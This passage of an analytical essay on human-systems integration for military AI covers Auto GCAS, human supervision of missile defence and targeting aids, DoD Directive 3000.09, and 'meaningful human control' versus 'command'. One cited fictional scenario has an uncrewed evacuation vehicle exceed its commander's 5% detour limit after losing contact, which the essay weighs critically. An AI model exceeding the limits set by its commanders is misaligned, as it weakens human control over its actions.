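This objection is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on uncaught errors, since human checking loses value if a machine's error rate falls faster than its workload grows. The review cited by Wilson and colleagues suggests that the kind of work matters too, since combinations of people and AI lost performance on decision tasks but gained on creative ones. A person may therefore add more by drafting a plan with AI than by approving or rejecting its targets.

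The best military example for the objection is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. This may happen when pilots black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. A warning is no use to an unconscious pilot, as *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) points out, so Auto GCAS flies the aircraft itself.

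Its computer uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict a collision. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to act but can override it.

A simplified calculation shows why the system waits so long. An F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5g pull-up uses about 140 metres of height, and rolling level first might take a second, which uses another 100. The system therefore has to act by about 240 metres above flat ground. If a conscious pilot attacking a ground target plans to pull up at 400 metres, that is only 1.6 seconds before it would be too late. If cautious engineers added a 200-metre safety margin, the system would take control at 440 metres and spoil every such attack.

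Engineers call it a nuisance activation when a ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) takes control from the pilot unnecessarily. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists the system's priorities in order, with its main purpose last: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, a system with these priorities does nothing when it is unclear whether the danger is real or whether intervening would help.

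A collision-avoidance system that waits longer before intervening probably saves more pilots, because they are more likely to keep it switched on. One pilot in a study cited by Hobbs and Li thought a single mistake by the system would lead pilots to turn it off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a version that intervenes early prevents 99% of collisions when switched on, but pilots leave it on for only 60% of flights. It prevents about 59% of collisions overall. A version that waits longer prevents only 90% when switched on, but pilots leave it on for 99% of flights, so it prevents about 89% overall.

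Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a NEWSru.co.il article on Israel's plan to fit the system to its own F-16s, reports that the head of the company's Israeli business gave the same totals, as a minimum, in December 2026. Hobbs and Li had already given these totals in 2023, so either there have been no saves since or the company has not updated its count. The count comes from the maker, but each save is more credible because the system intervenes so late that a pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already.

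#### Did human factors matter less?

Human factors did matter less during the flight with Auto GCAS. Nobody supervises the system or approves its takeovers, and a better display would probably add little to its safety. It also avoids most of the problems Bainbridge described, because it reverses the usual roles. The pilot flies, which maintains the pilot's skills and awareness of the situation, and the machine monitors for the rare impending collision with the ground.

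Human factors still mattered a great deal in the design of Auto-GCAS. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided nuisance activations, whether it recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would, and whether training demonstrated its reliability. Joseph Lyons says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots at first did not really like a system that takes full control. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that the system was generally well received. Interviews can explain why pilots accept a system, but they don't measure how often pilots leave it on.

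Even reliable automation can't prevent an accident if people don't use it. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes a 2015 accident in which the crew of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter became disoriented in fog at night. They had set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late, and all 11 people aboard died. The presentation treats the long delay in fitting Auto GCAS as another case of distrust.

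The success of Auto GCAS therefore supports the objection about supervision, but it does not justify doing less HSI, because the engineers settled the main human-factors question before the aircraft took off. They could do this partly because the task is unusually well suited to automation. Nobody disguises the ground, and the pilot always wants to avoid hitting it. Hobbs and Li note that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so engineers can inspect how it works. A system that identifies enemy vehicles has none of these advantages.

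It is also hard to know whether a machine is reliable. If a targeting system makes no errors in 300 representative trials, its true error rate could still be around 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. That would mean 100 errors in 10,000 uses. Reducing human checks without better evidence means hoping the error rate is lower. An enemy can also change conditions overnight so that the trials no longer represent them.

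### The full-autonomy objection

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that even a vehicle that completes its mission without an operator has a human side to engineer. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to do a job without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle is dangerous, and giving it too little wastes its ability. NASA, for instance, did not fully trust the autonomous capabilities of its early Mars rovers and had a large team of engineers micromanage them.

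A machine's self-sufficiency also depends on where it is. A thermostat can regulate a house without supervision, but an ordinary one would not work outdoors in Antarctica, to use an example from the same paper. Somebody has to judge whether the conditions still suit the machine. In a 2012 report quoted in the paper, the Defense Science Board told commanders that people supervise all machines to some degree.

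When an attack drone loses contact with its base after launch, someone has already chosen its search area, the kinds of target it may attack, when it must give up and the conditions under which it may launch. Other people have loaded its maps and maintained its sensors. If it hits a bus, investigators will question these people and their commanders because, as Bradshaw and colleagues put it, only people are held responsible for consequences.

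These human decisions can matter more than before. Suppose an officer has a 1% chance of entering the wrong boundary for a search area. If officers set up 200 drones separately, and their mistakes are independent, an average of two drones will have the wrong boundary. If one officer enters a boundary that all 200 drones share, the average is still two, but there is a 99% chance that no drone has the wrong boundary and a 1% chance that all 200 do. A second person who checks the shared boundary protects all 200 drones at once, so on average that check spares 200 times as many drones from a wrong boundary as a check on one drone would.

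#### How many people does an uncrewed aircraft need?

A vehicle with no one on board can still need people to operate it. Bradshaw and colleagues list military uncrewed aircraft among the demanding systems in which people have filled crucial, expert roles. Remotely piloted aircraft are not fully autonomous, but they are a useful test of whether uncrewed aircraft need only a small staff.

A control-station seat that must be filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that is 4.2 people, before allowing for leave, illness or training. An aircraft that needs a pilot and a sensor operator at all times therefore needs at least 8.4 people for those two seats. The uncrewed aircraft's endurance, which makes it attractive, creates this demand for staff. A conventional jet never creates the same demand because it would struggle to stay up for days.

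More autonomy could reduce these numbers. If one crew could control four aircraft at once, filling the seats for four continuous patrols would take about 8 people instead of about 34. But analysts would still have four video streams to interpret, and maintainers would have just as many aircraft to repair, so a force that counts only pilots will overestimate how much autonomy reduces staffing. Even Auto GCAS, which needs no operator, needs maintainers. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows one working on its components in an avionics shop in New Mexico.

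It may also use the saving to run more patrols. Bradshaw and colleagues call this the law of stretched systems, a term from David Woods and Erik Hollnagel: people use any improvement in a system to do more work, or to do it faster. Bradshaw and colleagues also say the US Navy originally founded its HSI programme on a belief that more autonomous machines would allow smaller crews on large ships. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) describes as myths the beliefs that automation reduces the need for people and for training.

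Both papers are essays by specialists in human-machine work, and Hawley co-wrote the second. They are more convincing about the existence of hidden staff than about their number. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some industrial jobs. Some military systems may well need fewer people in total after automation.

The reply to the full-autonomy objection also risks becoming trivial. If a machine's human side includes everyone who designed, repaired or ordered it, then every machine has one, even a hand grenade. CDAO needs the stronger point that particular human decisions matter more as autonomy grows. The shared boundary is a good example of this. A drone that its operator can recall at any moment is a weaker example, because the operator can still correct a bad start.

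### The futility objection

The most damaging objection is that people matter but cannot supervise machines effectively. If so, better interfaces would only make dangerous systems look acceptable.

Green (2021) makes this case for civilian government in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policy documents on the use of algorithms in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a computer. Others emphasize that officials may use their own discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human oversight. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

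Much of his evidence comes from people using algorithms in their jobs. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended release, which typically made the results worse. The usual remedies did not help much. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

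These officials generally had far more time than a missile-defence crew, so time pressure can only strengthen Green's argument. But soldiers who train together on one system for months might do better than judges who glance at a risk score. Green also cites a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

He also argues that a human overseer makes it easier to blame the wrong person. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

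Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of phrases like "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They trace the problem to two meanings of "loop". In a control loop, a person or computer receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. But a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" only keeps you informed. An officer who watches strikes appear on a map is in the loop in the second sense, but may have no power to stop them. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions, and what evidence there is for it.

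#### Giving people a task they can do

The best reply to the futility objection is that it describes bad function allocation. A competent HSI team would look for decisions that people have the time and knowledge to make. Where software assigns interceptors in under a second, the team would not ask an officer to approve each assignment, just as the designers of Auto GCAS did not require an unconscious pilot to approve a pull-up.

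In missile defence, commanders could decide when the automatic mode is appropriate, which parts of the sky it covers and which kinds of track it may engage. They can make these choices well in advance, whereas Patriot crews in Iraq could not make them in the minute before a shot.

People can sometimes exercise judgement in minutes as well. Keating gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he correctly believed that the computer was wrong. His case shows that the job requires independent knowledge to compare with the computer's output and enough time to use it, though one success doesn't show that officers in his position usually judge correctly.

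An officer who is too slow to approve a shot will usually be too slow to veto it, so moving a person from approving actions to supervising them is not enough to solve the problem of speed. Hobbs and Li suggest that a human on the loop is appropriate where human decisions may be too slow and nobody needs to approve each one. In those cases, the person has to supervise something that changes more slowly than shots are fired, such as the threat level or the condition of the radar.

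Sometimes the analysis will show that no person can usefully supervise the system while it runs. Commanders then have to restrict its use, accept its error rate openly or do without it. HSI specialists can warn them that supervision won't work, but a programme manager with a deadline has good reason to ignore the warning. Green therefore wants agencies to show in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports any proposed human oversight, and to submit this justification for public review. A classified weapon is unlikely to get public review, but an independent tester could demand the same evidence in private.

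Green says it is an open empirical question whether better design can improve human oversight. He cites some promising results from methods such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. That takes time, so it suits an intelligence analyst much better than an air-defence crew.

His deeper worry is that effective oversight would make it harder to object to uses of algorithms that he considers unjust even when the algorithms are accurate. Better HSI cannot answer this, and people who oppose autonomous weapons on principle could have the same worry about a well-designed weapon.

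### Which systems and tasks does the claim cover?

CDAO's claim is much more plausible if it means that automation makes some of the remaining human work matter more. The task determines which work that is. The claim is wrong if it means that every AI-enabled system needs closer supervision than the system it replaced.

| Task | Human work that becomes more important | Human work that becomes less important |
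|---|---|---|
| Keeping an aircraft off the ground | Designing a takeover that pilots will leave switched on | Watching for the danger |
| Defending against many missiles at once | Deciding when to use the automatic mode and what it may engage | Approving each shot |
| Flying a long mission without contact | Setting the area, targets and time limits; maintenance | Steering |
| Proposing targets hours before a strike | Checking the evidence, with enough staff to do it | Compiling the list |
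| Sorting routine supply requests accurately | Occasional checks that the accuracy has held up | Reading every request |

The claim is strongest for the missions without contact, where people have few chances to correct an early mistake, and for the target proposals, where they have time to catch errors but often lack the staff or evidence. It is weakest for the supply requests, provided that mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Green reaches a similar view of civilian decisions. He would leave a decision mainly to the algorithm when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

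A system can also move from one kind of task to another without any change to its software. If a unit starts using its supply software to decide which field hospital gets the last blood plasma, mistakes can kill patients, and somebody has to notice the change in task before the software makes the first allocation.

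## Do effective and ethical employment depend on the same design qualities?

CDAO's second claim is that both effective and ethical employment of AI-enabled systems depend on how well the operator and the system work together. For example, supply software that sends the last blood plasma to the wrong hospital fails both the army and its patients. If CDAO is right, a commander who cares only about winning and a lawyer who cares only about protecting civilians should ask for much the same displays, training and controls.

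### The department's five principles

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it works, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
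- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** systems do what their designers intended and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off a system that misbehaves.

CDAO's guide links three of these principles to abilities an operator needs. The table's last column applies each ability to the autonomous minesweeper.

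| What the operator can do | Principle it supports | Use to the minesweeping mission |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and predict the system | Traceable | Choosing settings that suit the seabed |
| Decide when to use it | Responsible | Sending divers where the sonar works badly |
| Operate and stop it | Governable | Recalling the vessel when it searches the wrong area |

CDAO does not connect "equitable" and "reliable" to the operator in this way, probably because these qualities depend more on the model and its data. Suppose software that detects armed men in drone video wrongly flags 2% of unarmed men in one district and 8% in another, where farmers carry long tools. An operator who knows this can take more care in the farming district, but changing the display will not make the model equally accurate in both.

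The match with "traceable" is also only partial. An operator may learn from experience exactly when a model fails, even if nobody can trace the failures to their cause. That knowledge is enough to use the model well, but an investigator who has to explain a death needs to know the cause.

Governments outside the United States have also linked human-centred design with ethics. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the REAIM 2024 Blueprint for Action, which came from an international summit on military AI. The Blueprint states that military uses of AI should be "ethical and human-centric" and that humans must remain responsible for them. This shows that the idea is popular, but not that human-centred design leads to ethical conduct.

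### One false belief and a school bus

CDAO's best argument for the overlap is the example of a classifier that always returns its best guess, but whose operator believes it can return "I don't know".

Many image classifiers choose from a fixed list of categories. They give each category a score, then turn the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

Share for a category = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all categories

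Here exp(score) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power of the score. Suppose the list contains four military vehicles and the image shows a school bus. The software gives a score of 2 to "armoured carrier", 1 to "fuel truck", 0.5 to "missile launcher" and 0 to "tank". The shares are then 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%, and the software reports an armoured carrier. The formula cannot indicate that the vehicle is none of the four, and it would give one of them the highest share even if the picture showed an empty field.

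The operator expects the software to return "I don't know" for an unfamiliar vehicle, so he or she takes any label as a sign that the software recognised the vehicle. If the software labels 25 vehicles on a road as armoured carriers and 20 of them are school buses, only one label in five is right, but the operator expects nearly all of them to be. The software's test results would not reveal this problem if the testers never showed it a bus.

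If the operator fires on a bus, the mission suffers because the force wastes a missile, may reveal its position and leaves the real carriers untouched. The strike also defeats the purpose of the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones and to do everything feasible to verify a target. Whether the operator broke the law is less clear, because that depends on the information reasonably available to them. The developers and trainers who let the operator believe the software could abstain may deserve more of the blame.

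This particular belief is easy to correct. Developers could reword the label as "closest of four types: armoured carrier", or trainers could show every new operator how the software labels a bus. Either change would help the commander and the civilians equally.

Giving the software a real "I don't know" option is harder, and here the two goals start to diverge. Designers usually set a threshold, so that the software gives a label only if the winning share is high enough. Imagine a road with ten armoured carriers and 100 school buses. With a low threshold, the software might label nine of the carriers correctly and mistake ten buses for carriers. With a high one, it might find seven carriers and mistake one bus. A good control would show the commander this trade-off, but it can't determine how many missed carriers are acceptable to avoid mistaking one bus. A threshold also won't catch every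 error, because classifiers sometimes give a very high share to a label for an object unlike any they were trained on.

### Directive 3000.09

The same overlap appears in binding policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. According to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, this has become the most commonly cited definition in the field.

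Three of the directive's design requirements resemble standard HSI guidance. In the text of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* reproduced by ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, trained operators must readily understand the interface, which should show, for example, which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The system must also give transparent feedback on its status, and operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.

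Each of these design qualities would help win battles as well as prevent accidents. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, an interface that showed what the launchers would do once ready might have saved the pilot and kept Patriot in the war.

The directive's best-known rule is that design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The practical requirements make this rule achievable, since nobody can exercise judgement over a weapon whose status they can't see. But the rule requires more than that, because an operator could know exactly what a weapon is doing and still lack the time or authority to decide anything.

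The word "appropriate" can be read in many ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the policy explains that the rule requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. This flexibility lets the same rule cover both a missile-defence battery and a slow surveillance drone, but it also makes a violation hard to prove. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credits the department with taking the subject seriously but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns.

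Another limitation is that the directive covers only weapons. Software that only recommends targets to people, as Maven reportedly did before the Minab strike, can influence a decision to kill without being an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, and warns that using the various terms interchangeably risks dangerous oversights when deploying a system.

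#### Is the directive still in force?

The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as reversing several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

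The deadline was 3 September. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued one since. A new version could keep the interface requirements and weaken the rule on judgement, or do the reverse, so it would be a good test of whether officials think the two belong together.

Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the plan that June in a letter to the department, asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and other systems (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace after an incident, which would give adversaries a reason to trigger one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. His argument is about military effectiveness, but it supports the same safeguards that an ethicist would want.

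### Where the two goals part

A well-designed system can still be used for an unethical purpose. Suppose a government orders its army to find and kill journalists. The army's software tracks their phones, shows the evidence for each match, gives well-calibrated confidence figures and can be stopped with a button. Its operators have every ability in CDAO's table, and any improvement to the interface would help them kill more journalists. At best, good HSI gives an operator who understands what the system is doing a chance to refuse, and the system's records might later help a prosecutor.

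A less extreme conflict concerns time. A team might spend 30 minutes on each proposed strike: ten copying coordinates between programs, ten waiting for a colleague and ten checking whether civilians use the building. If new software removes the copying, the team could keep its 30-minute schedule and spend 20 minutes on the civilian check, or the commander could use the saved time to strike sooner and leave the check at ten. The software is equally usable in both cases, but the ethical benefit depends on how the commander uses the saved time.

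Removing a tedious step can also remove a chance to notice a mistake, as may have happened with the report on the Chinese ship. Designers who want to keep that chance would do better to add a deliberate check than to leave the tedious step in place.

The department's recent policy on defence against drones shows both sides of the conflict. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of September 2026 under which buying or delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. This requires the right people, policies, permissions and training, which is close to a definition of HSI. But the memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, and says officials should complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected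 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November, so some details may have changed.

Delay is also an ethical problem, since a base may lose soldiers to drones while it waits for a better counter-drone system. Ten days could be plenty of time to review a familiar weapon with good test data, but it seems much less adequate for a system whose behaviour depends on a model the reviewers have never seen.

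#### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, described a subtler conflict in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004). She argued that an interface can act as a moral buffer, distancing people psychologically from the consequences of their actions. Automation can increase that distance because operators may come to feel that the computer made the decision.

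An officer who redirects a cruise missile might see a line move from one icon to another. A designer who wants to reduce workload has good reason to keep the screen that simple, but the simplicity also removes every reminder that there are people at the target. A design that helps the officer work quickly and accurately could therefore also make killing feel like routine administration.

Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. 65% of participants continued to the maximum shock when the other person was in a separate room, compared with 40% when both were in the same room. This is fairly good evidence that distance matters, although Milgram's participants were civilians obeying a scientist, and he did not test interfaces.

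Operators can also be physically far from people without being morally distant from them. Drone crews may be thousands of kilometres from the people they watch, but they sometimes follow a person for days in clear video and see the results of a strike. Some of them suffer lasting psychological harm. What the screen shows therefore matters a great deal. More vivid images would not always improve decisions, since a distressed operator may judge badly. A reasonable compromise would be to show the facts that bear on the decision, such as the estimated number of civilians nearby, and to leave out anything whose only effect is to upset or soothe.

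#### The moral crumple zone

Another problem is that a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

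One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered from it. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. She argues that this neglected the role of the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them just as the airspeed readings failed.

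An officer may have to approve a machine's decision without being able to judge it. Suppose a weapon's display has 12 fields containing every fact relevant to a shot, and the officer has eight seconds to decide. After a mistaken shot, investigators will see from the log that all the information was on the screen. The design is traceable in the sense that they can reconstruct what happened, and a named officer is responsible. But nobody can read and weigh 12 facts in eight seconds, so the record makes the officer look more culpable than they were.

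Better HSI can reduce this danger. The log could also record how long the officer had and which fields they opened, and testers could check beforehand whether trained officers make good decisions in eight seconds. But the organisation that designs the log is often the one that would be blamed if the officer were not, so it has little incentive to collect evidence against itself.

### Is lawful conduct part of being effective?

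A common reply is that these conflicts arise from defining effectiveness too narrowly. The commander of a law-abiding force wants to destroy the enemy within the law. On this view, hitting a school bus is a failure even if the missile worked perfectly, and skipping a legal check to save time does not make the force more efficient, because acting lawfully is part of the goal.

The reply is right about the school bus. It also describes how a well-run force should write its requirements, since a developer who has to count an unlawful strike as a failed mission will design differently from one who counts only hits. But it makes effective and ethical employment overlap partly by definition, so it can't also be evidence that they overlap. The army that kills journalists, whose commander has no lawful intent, would still count its operation as effective. Even a lawful commander has to decide how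 much risk to civilians is acceptable to protect their own troops, and calling all of that decision "effectiveness" does not make it easier.

Gallego's warning about bases suggests a version of the argument that relies less on definitions. Unlawful or careless strikes can lose a force its allies and public support, so ethical conduct may help the force in the long run, and probably does in many wars. But a unit that strikes quickly benefits immediately, while the harm may fall on somebody else years later, so the unit would not learn to be careful from its own results.

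David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, goes further and argues that autonomy can improve ethical conduct. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for a similar view in detail. Machines do not fire out of fear, anger or revenge, and an uncrewed machine does not have to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire until the target identification is more certain.

If nobody had been at the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, the force could have risked losing a radar to give the software time to reclassify the aircraft. More autonomy might therefore have saved the two airmen, although waiting could have exposed people elsewhere if Patriot had lost its radar during a missile attack.

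But this benefit depends on a commander who chooses to have the machine wait before firing. The commander could instead use it to attack more often, because no soldier's life is at stake. The machine also has to tell a bus from an armoured carrier. If it can't, it is more dangerous than a frightened soldier who can, even though it feels no fear. Arkin compares machines with real soldiers, who do commit atrocities, which is fairer than comparing them with ideal ones. Still, settling the question would take data on how machines and soldiers perform in the same conditions, and little of that is public.

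These replies weaken the claim that effectiveness and ethics are opposed. They don't show that better performance alone produces ethical conduct, because each reply depends on a commander who wants to act ethically.

### Human control or human command?

The most common name for what an ethical system must preserve is *meaningful human control*. Campaigners and diplomats adopted the phrase out of concern that an autonomous weapon could roam a large area for a long time with no supervisor. It has no agreed definition, and Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations expert group on these weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They draw on two earlier reviews to identify four elements that most definitions share:

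- The operator has enough training and clear, reliable information to make informed decisions.
- The operator can change, stop or redirect the system, and has enough time to understand the situation before doing so.
- Engineers have designed and tested the system to behave predictably and reliably.
- An accountability framework covers the system's whole life, from design to retirement.

These are largely the same qualities that CDAO and Directive 3000.09 call for. The element about time is the most demanding because it rules out the eight-second approval.

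Hepworth and colleagues in Australia argue that control is the wrong goal for military robots. Constant supervision needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. It also slows the machine to its supervisor's speed, which defeats much of the purpose of making it autonomous. They instead propose *meaningful human command*, modelled on mission command, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

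Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 with a slightly different meaning. In her version, people instruct the system in advance for a range of situations, much as patients state in advance which medical treatments they would accept. Hepworth and colleagues instead rely on the commander's intent to cover situations that nobody listed.

| | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|
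| The person's main task | Watching the system and intervening | Setting its purpose, limits and acceptable risk |
| When the person uses judgement | During the mission | Mostly beforehand, and when the system asks |
| If the radio link fails | The person can no longer intervene | The system continues within the commander's intent |
| What accountability rests on | An operator's ability to understand and override the system | The chain of command and the controls of the whole unit |

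They illustrate their proposal with a fictional casualty evacuation. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle and tells it to value concealment over speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. When the trail is dusty, the vehicle slows down, which adds 2–3%, and reports this without asking permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves it afterwards.

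The vehicle's choice seems right, since waiting could have killed the patient. The case also shows how much the commander has to foresee. The order did not say what to do if the radio failed, so the outcome depended on how the vehicle responded to losing contact. A commander who expected it to stop and wait would have had a false mental model, like the operator who expected the classifier to signal uncertainty.

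The example does not transfer easily to the use of force. A weapon that exceeded its limits because it could not reach its commander would be very hard to defend. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. Hepworth and colleagues want their concept to apply to all military AI, but an evacuation is a relatively easy case because everyone agrees on the aim and the vehicle is not being used as a weapon.

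Their evidence that machines are ready for such orders is also weak. In 2020 Robert Bunker judged that the mission-command principles of shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative applied to machines only in part. Hepworth and colleagues change all four judgments to "yes", sometimes with qualifications, based on recent progress in AI and their own story. The story can explain what machine initiative would look like, but they decided that its vehicle would succeed, so its success is not evidence that a real one would.

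They are more persuasive about the risk of misunderstanding. In another of their examples, a logistics vehicle always stays close to the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers start to treat it like a loyal dog. It does so because a quirk in its training makes it favour a familiar beacon. Soldiers who think the vehicle is loyal might expect it to stay with a wounded sergeant whose beacon has broken, but it would drive away.

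Command therefore needs the same design qualities as control, but needs most of them earlier. A commander who can't intervene has to know before the mission what the machine can do, how it will interpret an order and what it will do when the order no longer covers the situation. Hepworth and colleagues accept this, and call for realistic training with the machines and for designs that report back to commanders how a robot has interpreted its orders.

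Their approach to blame moves responsibility away from the last person to touch the controls, which should make moral crumple zones less common. They also argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of such a system, so there is no real gap in responsibility. But when many people are in that chain, each can have a good reason to blame the others. Responsibility at the level of the unit works only if someone in the unit has the authority to refuse the machine and knows enough about it to do so.

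### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

The example of the army that kills journalists shows that the shared qualities are not sufficient for ethical employment. They are not sufficient for effective employment either, because even an operator who understands a model perfectly can't use it to find tanks if the model can't detect them.

These design qualities seem necessary for both effective and ethical employment when a force uses a system many times in changing conditions, because it can't rely on luck. Somebody with authority over the system has to be able to predict roughly what it will do, decide where to use it and stop further use when it goes wrong. That person may be a commander or a tester rather than the operator. The qualities are not strictly necessary for any single use. An operator who completely misunderstands the classifier might still fire at a real armoured carrier and harm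 no civilians. Nor does every system need every quality at every moment. Nobody can recall a bullet, and Auto GCAS takes over from an unconscious pilot without needing a decision from them.

Effective and ethical employment can still require the same design qualities in different amounts. Suppose a better display costs $2 million a year and prevents one strike on a bus each year. A commander who counts only military losses saves perhaps one missile, worth $200,000, and should reject the display. If the bus carries 30 children, almost anyone who counts their lives should buy it. The commander would agree with a lawyer on what makes a display better, but would stop paying for improvements much sooner. If a programme sets its HSI budget by combat results alone, every purchase could improve both effectiveness and ethics, yet the programme could still spend far too little to protect civilians.

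## How are these qualities designed in and tested?

To tell whether a better display is worth $2 million a year, somebody has to measure how it changes operators' decisions. Before that, designers have to decide what the operator's job is and build something for the operator to try. For example, an army might want software to label military vehicles in video from a reconnaissance drone and rank them for an artillery battery. The software would be a target-recognition aid with no ability to fire weapons, and its operator would accept or reject each label.

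### Dividing the work

Design starts with function allocation. A simple method is to list every task, including the dull ones, and write down who does it, who can overrule them and who answers for the result. The army's first attempt might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Who has authority over it | Who is responsible for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify vehicles | The aid proposes a label and the operator checks it | Operator | Operator |
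| Prioritise them | The aid ranks them | Battery commander | Battery commander |
| Engage them | Gun crew | Battery commander | Battery commander |
| Monitor the aid | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Stop the aid | Software administrator at brigade headquarters | Administrator | Operator |

The bottom row shows a mismatch between responsibility and control. If snow starts to fall and the aid begins labelling tractors as armoured carriers, the operator is responsible for stopping it but has to radio headquarters to ask, while the wrong labels keep arriving. A switch on the operator's console that hides the labels and keeps the video would fix this cheaply.

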